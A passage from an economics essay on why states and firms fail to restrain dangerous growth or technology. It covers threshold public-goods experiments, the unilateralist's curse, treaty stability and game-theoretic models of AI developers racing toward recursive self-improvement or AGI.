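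| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | What a player can expect to keep if nobody contributes | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 percent, the players were better off giving nothing, so those groups were not wrong to miss the target. The result at 90 percent is more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though reaching it was worth five times as much as giving up. Most of them missed by a small amount. A player who hopes the others will make up a shortfall has a reason to hold back, and if several players do this, the whole group loses.

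Groups can do better when their members can talk and know exactly where the threshold lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose targets and make pledges beforehand, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

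Nearly all the groups that knew the threshold reached it. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost each player €6. A player who held back one chip would have saved €1 but lost €15. The threat of catastrophe turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game with a good equilibrium, like the stag hunt. Groups also cooperated when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. The group would have done best to contribute all 200. Above 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Adding the 5 cents that every chip returned to each player anyway, the group gained €2, but a player who contributed a €1 chip got back only 20 cents. So each player had reason to keep her expensive chips. If everyone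 did that, the total could not exceed 100 and catastrophe was certain. Contributing even a cheap chip then lost the player money, because it cost 10 cents and returned 5. Most of these groups contributed fewer than 100 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why countries agree on a goal for avoiding catastrophe and then act as if the danger did not exist. Barrett points out that the United Nations climate convention implies that climate change becomes "dangerous" above some concentration of greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly what that concentration is. Better science could help by narrowing the range. If the players had known the threshold to within 10 chips instead of 100, an extra chip would have cost €1 and been worth €1.55 to the player who gave it, so even a selfish player would have had reason to give it. Real governments differ in size and answer to voters, so they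 might still fail to reach a threshold that students would reach.

### When one government is enough to cause disaster

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh includes safer laboratories and better monitoring of new diseases among the measures that each government hopes others will pay for. Monitoring depends on total effort, since every additional station is useful. Laboratory safety is a weakest-link problem, meaning that the outcome depends on the participant who does least. A dangerous pathogen that escapes from the world's most careless laboratory can cause an outbreak however safe the other laboratories are.

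The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated such problems in 1983 with a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall beside their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Smallpox eradication was similar, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived.

The ten-country model becomes a weakest-link problem if benefits depend only on the lowest level of restraint any country chooses. If each unit of this minimum is worth 10 to every country and all ten choose 10, each still ends with 50. But a country that drops back to 1 now ends with 9.5, instead of the 90.5 it would get in the original model, so it has no reason to defect. Separate governments could therefore match the joint plan exactly.

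The ten countries could also do very badly, because every lower level of restraint is also an equilibrium if all of them choose it. No country gains by doing more than the country that does least, and one that tries to lead by example can lose heavily. If nine countries choose 10 and the tenth chooses 1, each of the nine ends with −40.

In an experiment on this kind of game, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose effort levels from 1 to 7. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Within ten rounds, most players were choosing 1. When people played repeatedly in pairs, most pairs reached 7, since it is much easier to be confident that one partner will choose a high level than that a whole group will. This suggests that two or three countries able to develop a technology could coordinate restraint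 more easily than 190 countries could coordinate laboratory safety.

One government can also cause a disaster with the best intentions. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would do more harm than good. Every government studies the question honestly and wants what is best for the world, but each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If 190 governments judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

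1 − 0.99^190,

or about 85 percent. The most optimistic government in effect decides for everyone. To bring the chance down to 5 percent, each government would have to be wrong only about once in 3,700 decisions.

The result changes a great deal if governments influence one another or if few of them are able to act.

| Who can go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| **190 governments that judge independently** | 85% |
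| **190 governments in ten blocs, each of which judges as one** | 10% |
| **Five governments that judge independently** | 5% |
| **190 governments that always reach the same judgement** | 1% |

Governments that read the same scientific reports tend to make the same mistakes, so the 85 percent figure is probably too high for most real cases. But if all 190 governments always agree, then in the 1 percent of cases where one of them is wrong, they are all wrong and none of them objects.

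Having only a few capable governments offers less protection if they face the decision repeatedly. If five governments reconsider the project every year, each with an independent 1 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one will approve it within 50 years is about 92 percent. Technologies also tend to become cheaper, so more governments, and eventually companies, can use them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who is alone in wanting to go ahead should ask why everyone else has held back. If 189 governments have considered the same question and declined, the 190th has good evidence that it is mistaken. This reasoning fails if the others never considered the question, or if they held back only because they lacked the money.

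The curse also works in reverse when every country has a veto. If a plan for restraint would be good for the world and each of 190 governments has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, a unanimity rule will block the plan 85 percent of the time. Letting any country veto a dangerous project therefore protects the world from the most reckless government, but extending that veto to safety measures would let the most stubborn government block them.

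All these calculations assume that a government goes ahead only because it misjudges what is good for the world. A government that judges the danger correctly may still go ahead to gain an advantage over its rivals.

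## How rivalry raises the price of restraint

A country that gives up some growth can afford fewer weapons, less research and less influence over other governments than it otherwise could. The ten-country model leaves this out. In that model, a country that restrains itself while others do not loses output but is no less safe.

### Growth as a source of power

Suppose two rivals have economies of the same size and each spends 2 percent of GDP on its armed forces. One grows by 3 percent a year and the other stops growing. After 25 years, the first can spend 2.1 times as much on defence without raising its share of GDP, and the second would have to spend 4.2 percent of its GDP to match it. If both had stopped growing, neither would have fallen behind, so rivalry makes restraint more expensive only for a country that restrains its growth alone.

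Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, which leave a country better off than it was, from relative gains, which leave it better off compared with a rival. In *Dealing with dangerous abundance*, Hasselbalch and Kranke (2024) describe how the main schools treat growth. Realists think states must protect themselves because no higher authority will, so they want a country to outgrow its competitors and be able to afford a relatively larger military. Liberals care more about the absolute gains that countries can share through trade. Hasselbalch and Kranke criticize both schools for taking the need for growth for granted.

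Relative gains can change which game two countries are playing. In the stag hunt over a dangerous technology, each country gives up 3 units of output if it practises restraint, and each avoids a loss of 4 if both do. Suppose a country also gains 0.5 for every unit by which its output exceeds its rival's, and the rival loses the same amount.

| | B restrains | B grows |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −4.5, 1.5 |
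| **A grows** | 1.5, −4.5 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by growing even if it is certain that B will restrain itself (a payoff of 1.5 against 1). The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance is no longer enough. In the pollution game, which was already a prisoner's dilemma, the penalty needed to make restraint worthwhile rises from 1 unit to 2.5.

Countries may care about relative gains even if none wants to attack anyone. In a security dilemma, when one state tries to make itself safer, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and all end up less secure. John Herz coined the term in 1950. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. Growth makes the dilemma harder to escape because its purpose is unclear. A shipyard, for example, can build ferries or warships.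 A government that wants growth only to reduce poverty can say so, but it can't promise how its successors will use the money.

### How tightly rivalry ties states to growth

According to the IMF's *We Must Change the Nature of Growth* (2024), reliable measures of the size of an economy appeared only in the 1940s, and the Cold War then made GDP growth a central goal for governments, because outgrowing the enemy suggested both military strength and better ideas.

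Albert (2024) argues in *Growth hegemony and post-growth futures* that rivalry still pushes states to grow their economies, alongside capitalist competition and a widespread belief that growth is progress. The European Union is rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and growth lets governments pay for weapons without taking money from pensions or climate policy. China's state has more control over its economy, which in theory frees it from some market pressure to grow. But Albert cites former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who thinks China needs growth of 5 to 6 percent a year to modernise its military and meet its other main aims.

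Some people who want to end growth accept much of this. The Green European Foundation acknowledges that a country's power depends on trade, aid, technology and defence, which are closely linked to GDP. In *Can Europe Defend Itself Without Economic Growth*, an interview by Wouters, the Belgian strategist Sven Biscop says that Europe could build a perfect society and soon lose it if it lacked the power to defend it. He concludes that Europe should be careful not to weaken itself too much relative to its rivals, but not that it has to grow as fast as they do. He also mentions estimates that closer military integration would save EU countries €20 billion to €120 billion a year, when they were spending a little over €200 billion on defence. But he doubts that the end of growth would lead to closer integration, since governments protect their own arms industries and don't trust one another to help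 if they are attacked.

Japan is a good test of whether rivalry leaves states no choice but to grow. As Albert points out, its GDP has nearly levelled off since the 1990s, and it has remained stable and prosperous. In the mid-1990s its economy was several times as large as China's at market exchange rates, but China's is now more than four times as large as Japan's. Japan has not been invaded, even though few countries have lost so much economic ground to a neighbour in peacetime.

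However, Japan hosts American bases and has a treaty that commits the United States to defend it. Italy, whose economy barely grew between 2000 and 2020, belongs to NATO. Both could neglect their relative position because a stronger ally maintained its own. Neither country chose to grow slowly. Japanese governments have spent decades trying to speed up growth, and in 2022 they decided to raise defence spending towards 2 percent of GDP, after keeping it near 1 percent for most of the time since the 1960s.

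So a rich country with a reliable protector can probably stop growing without much danger. The protector and its main rival would find this much harder. Albert's scenario for a post-growth world, which he calls unlikely, fits this pattern. In it, several European countries go first, once the threat from Russia has faded, and the United States and China follow only when they agree to cut their military spending together.

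### Futures that almost nobody chose

Competition can also change the world without anyone deciding to compete. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count as one, because the parties chose it.

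Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies could support more people, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

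This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players understand their choices and follow their own interests. A band of foragers and its neighbours could all refuse to farm out of conviction, and the farmers would still eventually outnumber them. For the same reason, persuading most of the world to value something above growth may not be enough if the few who disagree can gradually displace the rest.

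Assadi also gives evidence against his worry. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they could probably become more competitive by relaxing the rules. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Modern countries evidently have some freedom to do what they prefer even when it makes them less competitive. But the disadvantage is usually small. A country can pay somewhat more for electricity for decades without losing a war over it, and it falls behind even less if its rivals have similar rules. Halving its growth would set it back much further.

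Assadi suspects that this freedom may not last. People today live far above subsistence, but a fixed stock of resources may yield only so much wealth. If incomes stopped growing and populations didn't, people would eventually have nothing to spare. Technology also changes so quickly that the practices best suited to one period have no time to spread before the next begins. If it slowed down, competition would have time to weed out less suited practices. The argument about population looks weak today, when birth rates are falling in most of the world. It is stronger over many centuries, since groups that go on having large families would make up a growing share of the population. He thinks world government, strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future.

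### When danger deters and when it doesn't

Foragers could not have foreseen what farming would do to them, but governments and companies considering a dangerous technology can at least try to estimate the danger. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines whether a large enough danger would stop them from starting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. At a meeting he attended in October 2026, some people called the decision whether to start it a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed. He set up a small game to find out who was right.

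Each of two players either starts the process or refrains. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, but it does expected damage of *r* to each player. For example, *r* is 1 if there is a 5 percent chance of losing something worth 20 times the benefit. If both start and the risks add up, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*. The table gives your payoff.

| | The other starts | The other refrains |
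|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| **You refrain** | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes your payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other player does, so you gain by starting if *r* is below 1 and lose if it is above 1. When *r* is below 1/2, both players start and are better off than if neither had, because each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is positive. Between 1/2 and 1, both still start but end up worse off, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each gets −1/2. Above 1, neither starts, even without an agreement, because the danger to itself outweighs the gain.

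However, the risks from separate projects may not add together. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger, and you face the same risk *r* whether one or both of you start.

| | The other starts | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| **You refrain** | −*r* | 0 |

If *r* is above 1, the game is a stag hunt. You should refrain if the other player refrains, but if the other player starts, you should start too, because you face the danger anyway and can at least get the benefit. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. The middle column below extends his game to a second project that adds half as much risk as the first.

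| | Risks add up | Second project adds half as much | Second project adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both start and both gain** | *r* below 1/2 | *r* below 2/3 | *r* below 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Never |
| **Stag hunt** | Never | 1 to 2 | Above 1 |
| **Neither has reason to start** | Above 1 | Above 2 | Never |

People who disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma may really be disagreeing about how large the risk is, or how much a second project would add to it.

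If a second project adds no further danger, you need less trust in a rival to justify holding back as the danger grows. Refraining is the better choice if you think the other player's chance of refraining is above 1/*r*. At *r* = 3/2 you need to be more than two thirds sure, but at *r* = 10 a little over 10 percent is enough.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, since not starting seems the natural default. He imagines two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, either neighbour's candles will burn it all down. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But they have always lit tiny ones without harm, so when the shops suddenly sell only large ones, each expects the other to carry on as usual. AI developers may likewise expect each other to continue because they always have.

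Conitzer gives no extra advantage to a player who starts alone. Suppose the lead from starting alone is worth a further 1, and the player who falls behind loses 1. When risks add up, the prisoner's dilemma then extends from *r* = 1/2 to *r* = 2. When they don't, the range from 1 to 2 changes from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In both cases, rivals will knowingly run a danger when *r* is between 1 and 2. If neither had cared about getting ahead, that danger would have deterred them in the first case, and they could have avoided it by trusting each other in the second.

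The game also assumes that the players agree on *r*. If one thinks it is 1/4, the other thinks it is 3/2, and risks add up, the worried player refrains and the confident one goes ahead.

### Racing and pacing when rivals can watch each other

Conitzer's players choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

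Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a steady speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate that may rise with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit by more than its rival's progress lowers it.

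Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. When pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one falls behind, it hurries to catch up while the leader slows down or pauses. A leader already far above the threshold may decide that slowing down would sacrifice too much and keep racing.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's progress raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Suppose also that the threshold moves at half of full speed and that the hazard rate is the same at any distance above it. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by half of 20 minus 10, or 5 percentage points a year. A firm that slows to the threshold's pace while its rival races gives up half of 20, or 10 points a year. These two numbers divide the possibilities into three regions.

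In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year. Both firms then prefer a race to joint pacing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma between them. Yet even at 4 percent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years is only 45 percent. The firms count only their own lost profits, and everyone else who would suffer has no say.

Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can reach that equilibrium by slowing down if the other races regardless. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing from the start.

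Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, the leader gains by staying at the threshold for a while, because the danger comes from the leader's own technology.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold moved at nine tenths of full speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent, and a hazard rate of 4 percent would rule out permanent racing instead of making it inevitable. Firms that keep level with safety could then move almost as fast as firms that race, so they would give up little speed by pacing. Better safety research also makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the reason to pace, but this effect is smaller. Even so, if the hazard rate rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist however close safety research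 comes to full speed.

Patience helps when the danger grows as a race advances, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worst risks, which come late. Shulman warned that concern for the distant future can make rivalry worse, but he had in mind a contest for lasting control of the future, which gives a patient competitor more reason to race aggressively. Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete for profits that neither can secure for good, so the race mainly puts their future at risk and patience makes them more careful.

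Pacing also depends on each firm being able to see what the other does. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a firm could speed up in secret. Its rival may start racing after finding out, but by then the cheater has a lead the rival cannot close. The table gives the longest detection delay that pacing can survive, using the same numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent a year.

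| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibria if firms see everything at once | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| **4% a year** | Racing only | None |
| **5.1% a year** | Racing and pacing | About ten weeks |
| **5.5% a year** | Racing and pacing | About one year |
| **7% a year** | Racing and pacing | Nearly five years |
| **Above 10% a year** | Pacing only | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when firms are barely willing to pace. At higher hazard rates, a firm that cheats gains less from its lead because it is more likely to lose everything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

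They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The results are optimistic for both firms and countries because everybody in the model knows where the safety threshold is. In reality, nobody can say exactly how capable an AI system can become before current safety methods fail. This kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

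### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025). In the model, the size of a catastrophe does not affect whether rivals race if it would hit all of them equally.

Two players compete to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize of *V*, all of which goes to the player who deployed it. Otherwise both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

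first player: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second player: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Each player prefers to go first whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 9 and a disaster would cost each player 900. Deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 10, but it has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 110. Tan calls the range between 10 and 110 the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose. With a prize of 50, the expected payoff is −54 for the first player and −90 for the second. A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 210.

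If a disaster would cause a loss of 9,000, the region extends from a prize of 10 to one of 1,010. Tan says the higher risk fails to deter the race and enlarges the suicide region. The players are no keener to deploy, since they still start at a prize of 10, but deploying is now a bad bet over a wider range of prizes.

A greater danger does make a player keener to go first if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 85 percent. Going first then reduces its expected loss from disaster by 45, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Both players may reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about whose system is safer.

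Fudenberg and Koh's firms also share the catastrophe equally, yet it can deter them. The models disagree because Tan compares only being first with being second. In Tan's model, your rival deploys if you wait, so waiting cannot prevent the disaster. This amounts to looking only at the column of Conitzer's second table in which the other player starts. There, too, *r* doesn't affect the choice, because starting is better by exactly 1. The choice depends on *r* only in the column where the other player refrains.

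Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the more damage a war would do, the less attractive attacking becomes. He also notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the decision before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of going first.

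But the catastrophe drops out of the comparison only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose the rival might hold back if you do, in which case both of you get 0. With a prize of 50 and a loss of 900 from the disaster, waiting is better if the chance that your rival will deploy anyway is below 60 percent. If the loss is 9,000, that threshold rises to 96 percent. A larger catastrophe can therefore deter even a player who is fairly pessimistic about its rival. Whether AI developers are in Tan's situation depends on how far each one's decisions still affect the others', which they can learn by talking to and watching one another.

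The models also differ in what the winner gets. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race and the loser gets nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, the follower keeps earning and can catch up. Nuclear weapons were closer to the second case, since the United States was the only country that had them for just four years. Rivals might not have that long to catch up if a technology can improve itself.

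This difference matters for monitoring, which helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace themselves. Tan expects monitoring to calm players while both are far from success, because each can see that it has time for safety work. Near the end, monitoring could do the opposite, because a player who sees that its rival is about to win everything may deploy an unsafe system first.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to require a large deposit from anyone who deploys. Tan calculates that it must be twice one player's loss from the disaster, or 1,800 in the example, and admits that nobody could pay it if the disaster were global ruin. That figure assumes the player loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. Tan also suggests taking the deposit whenever a player deploys without a safety certificate, in which case 180 would be enough.

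The other option is to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. In the example, the first player would wait as long as a planner would only if the second player received about 48 percent of the prize. The players would have to agree on this in advance, and a winner with the kind of dominance Tan describes could refuse to share.

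## What treaties can achieve without an enforcer

Nobody can enforce promises between states to restrain growth, just as nobody can enforce a promise to share the prize in Tan's race. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and most modern treaties let a member leave after giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a state that leaves no longer has to comply, so a treaty that can't discourage members from leaving can't do much about cheating either. A wronged state can complain to the International Court of Justice, but the accused state can refuse to appear, and nobody can force it to accept a punishment.

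States nevertheless keep most of their treaty promises. Some scholars attribute this to custom and the fear of a bad reputation. A less encouraging explanation is that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than what they would have done anyway.

### How many countries will stay in?

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if, without an outside enforcer, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements can do little, and the ten-country model shows why. In that model, *q* units of restraint cost a country *q*²/2 and each unit gave every country 1, so each country ended with 9.5 when they decided separately and 50 when they decided jointly.

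Now let *m* of the ten sign a treaty and choose what is best for the members as a group, while the others decide alone. An extra unit from one member is worth *m* to the members together, so each restrains itself until *q* = *m*. Each outsider still chooses 1. Total restraint is

*m* × *m* + (10 − *m*) × 1 = *m*² − *m* + 10.

Subtracting each country's own cost gives the payoffs:

member: *m*²/2 − *m* + 10

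outsider: *m*² − *m* + 9.5.

A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a treaty with *m* − 1 members. Its gain from leaving is therefore

[(*m* − 1)² − (*m* − 1) + 9.5] − [*m*²/2 − *m* + 10] = (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3)/2.

This is negative for two members, zero for three and positive for any larger number.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
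| **2** | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| **4** | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| **5** | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| **10** | 50 | – | 81.5 |

No treaty with more than three members is stable. A third country gets 11.5 whether or not it joins the first two, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 14 inside and 15.5 outside, so it stays out. The three members then get 11.5 each and the seven outsiders get 15.5 each, for a total of 143. The total was 95 when all ten decided separately and 500 when they decided jointly, so the treaty closes about 12 percent of the gap. An early version of the example, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, has the same payoffs multiplied by 400.

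When a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members stop taking its benefit into account and restrain themselves less. A country that leaves a treaty of three saves 4 in costs but loses 4 in benefits because total restraint falls, so it gains nothing. A country that leaves a treaty of ten saves 49.5 and loses only 18. As treaties grow, the saving from leaving rises much faster than the loss.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that the limit of three countries holds however costly or beneficial restraint is. The limit doesn't depend on the number of countries either. With 190 countries, a treaty of three would close about 0.03 percent of the gap. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty may include anything from no countries to all of them. But Barrett found that when there are many countries, large treaties form only where cooperation adds little.

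The model also does not determine which three countries join, since each would rather stay out. Real countries differ, and those with the most to gain are the most likely to join.

Repeated dealings can deter cheating if governments expect cheats to be punished. Suppose all ten countries provide 10 units every year and agree that if anyone cheats, they will all go back to 1 unit for ever. A cheat then gets 90.5 in the first year instead of 50, and 9.5 a year after that. Cheating doesn't pay if governments value next year's payoff at more than half of this year's, which takes little patience. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. After somebody cheats, the other nine would each get 9.5 a year by carrying out their threat and 50 by forgiving the cheat and starting again, so a government that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating.

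Harstad describes another way treaties might gain members. A country that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest less in clean energy when a negotiation is near. If a country stays out, the rest may sign only a short treaty in the hope that it will join next time. They then invest less, which hurts the country that stayed out. Under some conditions, this discourages enough countries from staying out that a treaty can have many more than three members.

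### Broad and shallow, or deep and small

Many treaties have well over a hundred members. Barrett argues that they attract so many because they require very little. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises his prediction that either many countries will promise to do little or a few will promise to do a lot.

A shallow treaty can still be the better choice. Harstad lets each member count a benefit to another member at only a fraction *w* of its full value. This could result from negotiations in which each country proposes its own contribution, and offers slightly more than it would like to so that the others don't reject the deal. In the ten-country model, each member then provides 1 + *w*(*m* − 1) units, and nobody gains by leaving as long as

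*m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

If members count each other's benefits in full, *w* is 1 and the treaty is again limited to three members. If *w* is 2/9, all ten countries can belong. Each provides 3 units, as the members of the small treaty did, and gets a net benefit of 30 − 4.5 = 25.5. This closes about 40 percent of the gap instead of 12 percent. With 190 countries, a treaty designed in the same way would close about 2 percent, which is still very little but far more than 0.03 percent.

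### Threatening to abandon the treaty

Most environmental treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough rich and formerly communist ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

In the ten-country model, a clause requiring all ten to join would seem to remove free-riding completely. If nine have ratified, the tenth gets 50 if it joins and 9.5 if it refuses and the treaty collapses.

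But if a country refuses anyway, the other nine would get 9.5 each by abandoning the treaty and 41.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead without the hold-out. The hold-out would then get 81.5. A country that expects the others to go ahead has no reason to join. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, judged in its third assessment report that threats of this kind are not credible in the vast majority of cases.

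The hold-out might be too confident, though. A treaty of nine isn't stable either, and if members keep leaving until only three remain, the hold-out ends with 15.5. Harstad notes that farsighted countries may cooperate because they fear starting such a series of departures. The clause can also reassure a government that it won't bear the costs alone, which would be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt.

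*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports an experiment in which players voted on how many of them had to join before a treaty took effect. This minimum worked very well when the best result required everyone to take part. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked treaties that would have been profitable, perhaps because they resented letting others free ride. Requiring everyone to join avoids that resentment, but it also lets any single country block the treaty.

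### Three things "everyone must agree" can mean

People who say that global restraint needs unanimity may mean that every state must agree to a treaty's text, that all must join it, or that all must comply with it. Each requirement gives hold-outs a different kind of power.

If every state must consent to a treaty's text, one state can weaken the treaty by removing whatever it dislikes, even if it never intends to join. The UN climate talks have worked this way since 1995. *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* (Barrett, 2015) reports that the parties could not agree on another rule that year, so consensus applied by default.

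If a treaty needs every state to join, a hold-out can demand concessions in return for ratifying, without asking for changes to the text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol did not need every state, but it did need ratification by industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

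If a treaty works only when every state complies, as with a technology that one country could use to harm everybody, any member can demand payment by threatening to break the rules. It can repeat the threat every year, so paying it once may not be enough. States that have not signed can make the same threat, because the danger does not depend on who signed.

Relaxing one requirement for a treaty often makes another harder to meet. A majority can adopt a strict text, but the states it outvotes may then refuse to join. Penalties for breaking the rules may lead governments to demand weaker rules. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty succeeds only if it gets states to join, gets them to comply, and requires large cuts, all at once. It is easy to design a treaty that does only one or two of these.

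### Who should hold back?

The ten countries in the model are equally rich, so nobody disputes that they should make equal sacrifices. Real countries disagree about how to divide the sacrifices more than about almost anything else. Suppose a rich country and a poor one each have a billion people. The rich country emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the poor one 2, and they agree to halve their combined emissions from 12 billion tonnes to 6 billion.

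| Rule for sharing the limit | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal percentage cuts** | 5 tonnes per person, a cut of 50% | 1 tonne per person, a cut of 50% |
| **Equal emissions per person** | 3 tonnes per person, a cut of 70% | 3 tonnes per person, a rise of 50% |

Counting past emissions would give the poor country an even larger share. Its government can argue that the rich country got rich by emitting, and that losing income harms poor people more. The rich country's government can reply that most of the growth in emissions will come from poorer countries, and that factories will move there if those countries don't limit emissions.

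Kyoto set no limits on developing countries' emissions. Barrett thinks this was a serious mistake because it legitimised development based on fossil fuels. When negotiators agreed on the exemption in 1995, few worried about China's emissions, which later rose enormously. His criticism is fair, but poor countries still have a claim to grow. Helping them grow with cleaner energy would satisfy both sides if someone funded it.

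Economists call such payments side payments. Suppose one more unit of restraint would cost a poor country 6 and benefit it and nine richer countries by 1 each. The total benefit of 10 would exceed the cost, but the poor country would lose 5. If the other nine split that loss equally, each would pay about 0.56 and gain 1. But each would do better still if the other eight paid. The payment is itself a public good, so the rich countries face a free-rider problem in funding it.

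Barrett makes this point about the ozone treaty, where the hardest part was getting rich countries to keep paying. He still sees a use for payments. It would be unfair to punish a poor country for refusing to solve a problem that others care about more, and paying its costs removes that objection.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

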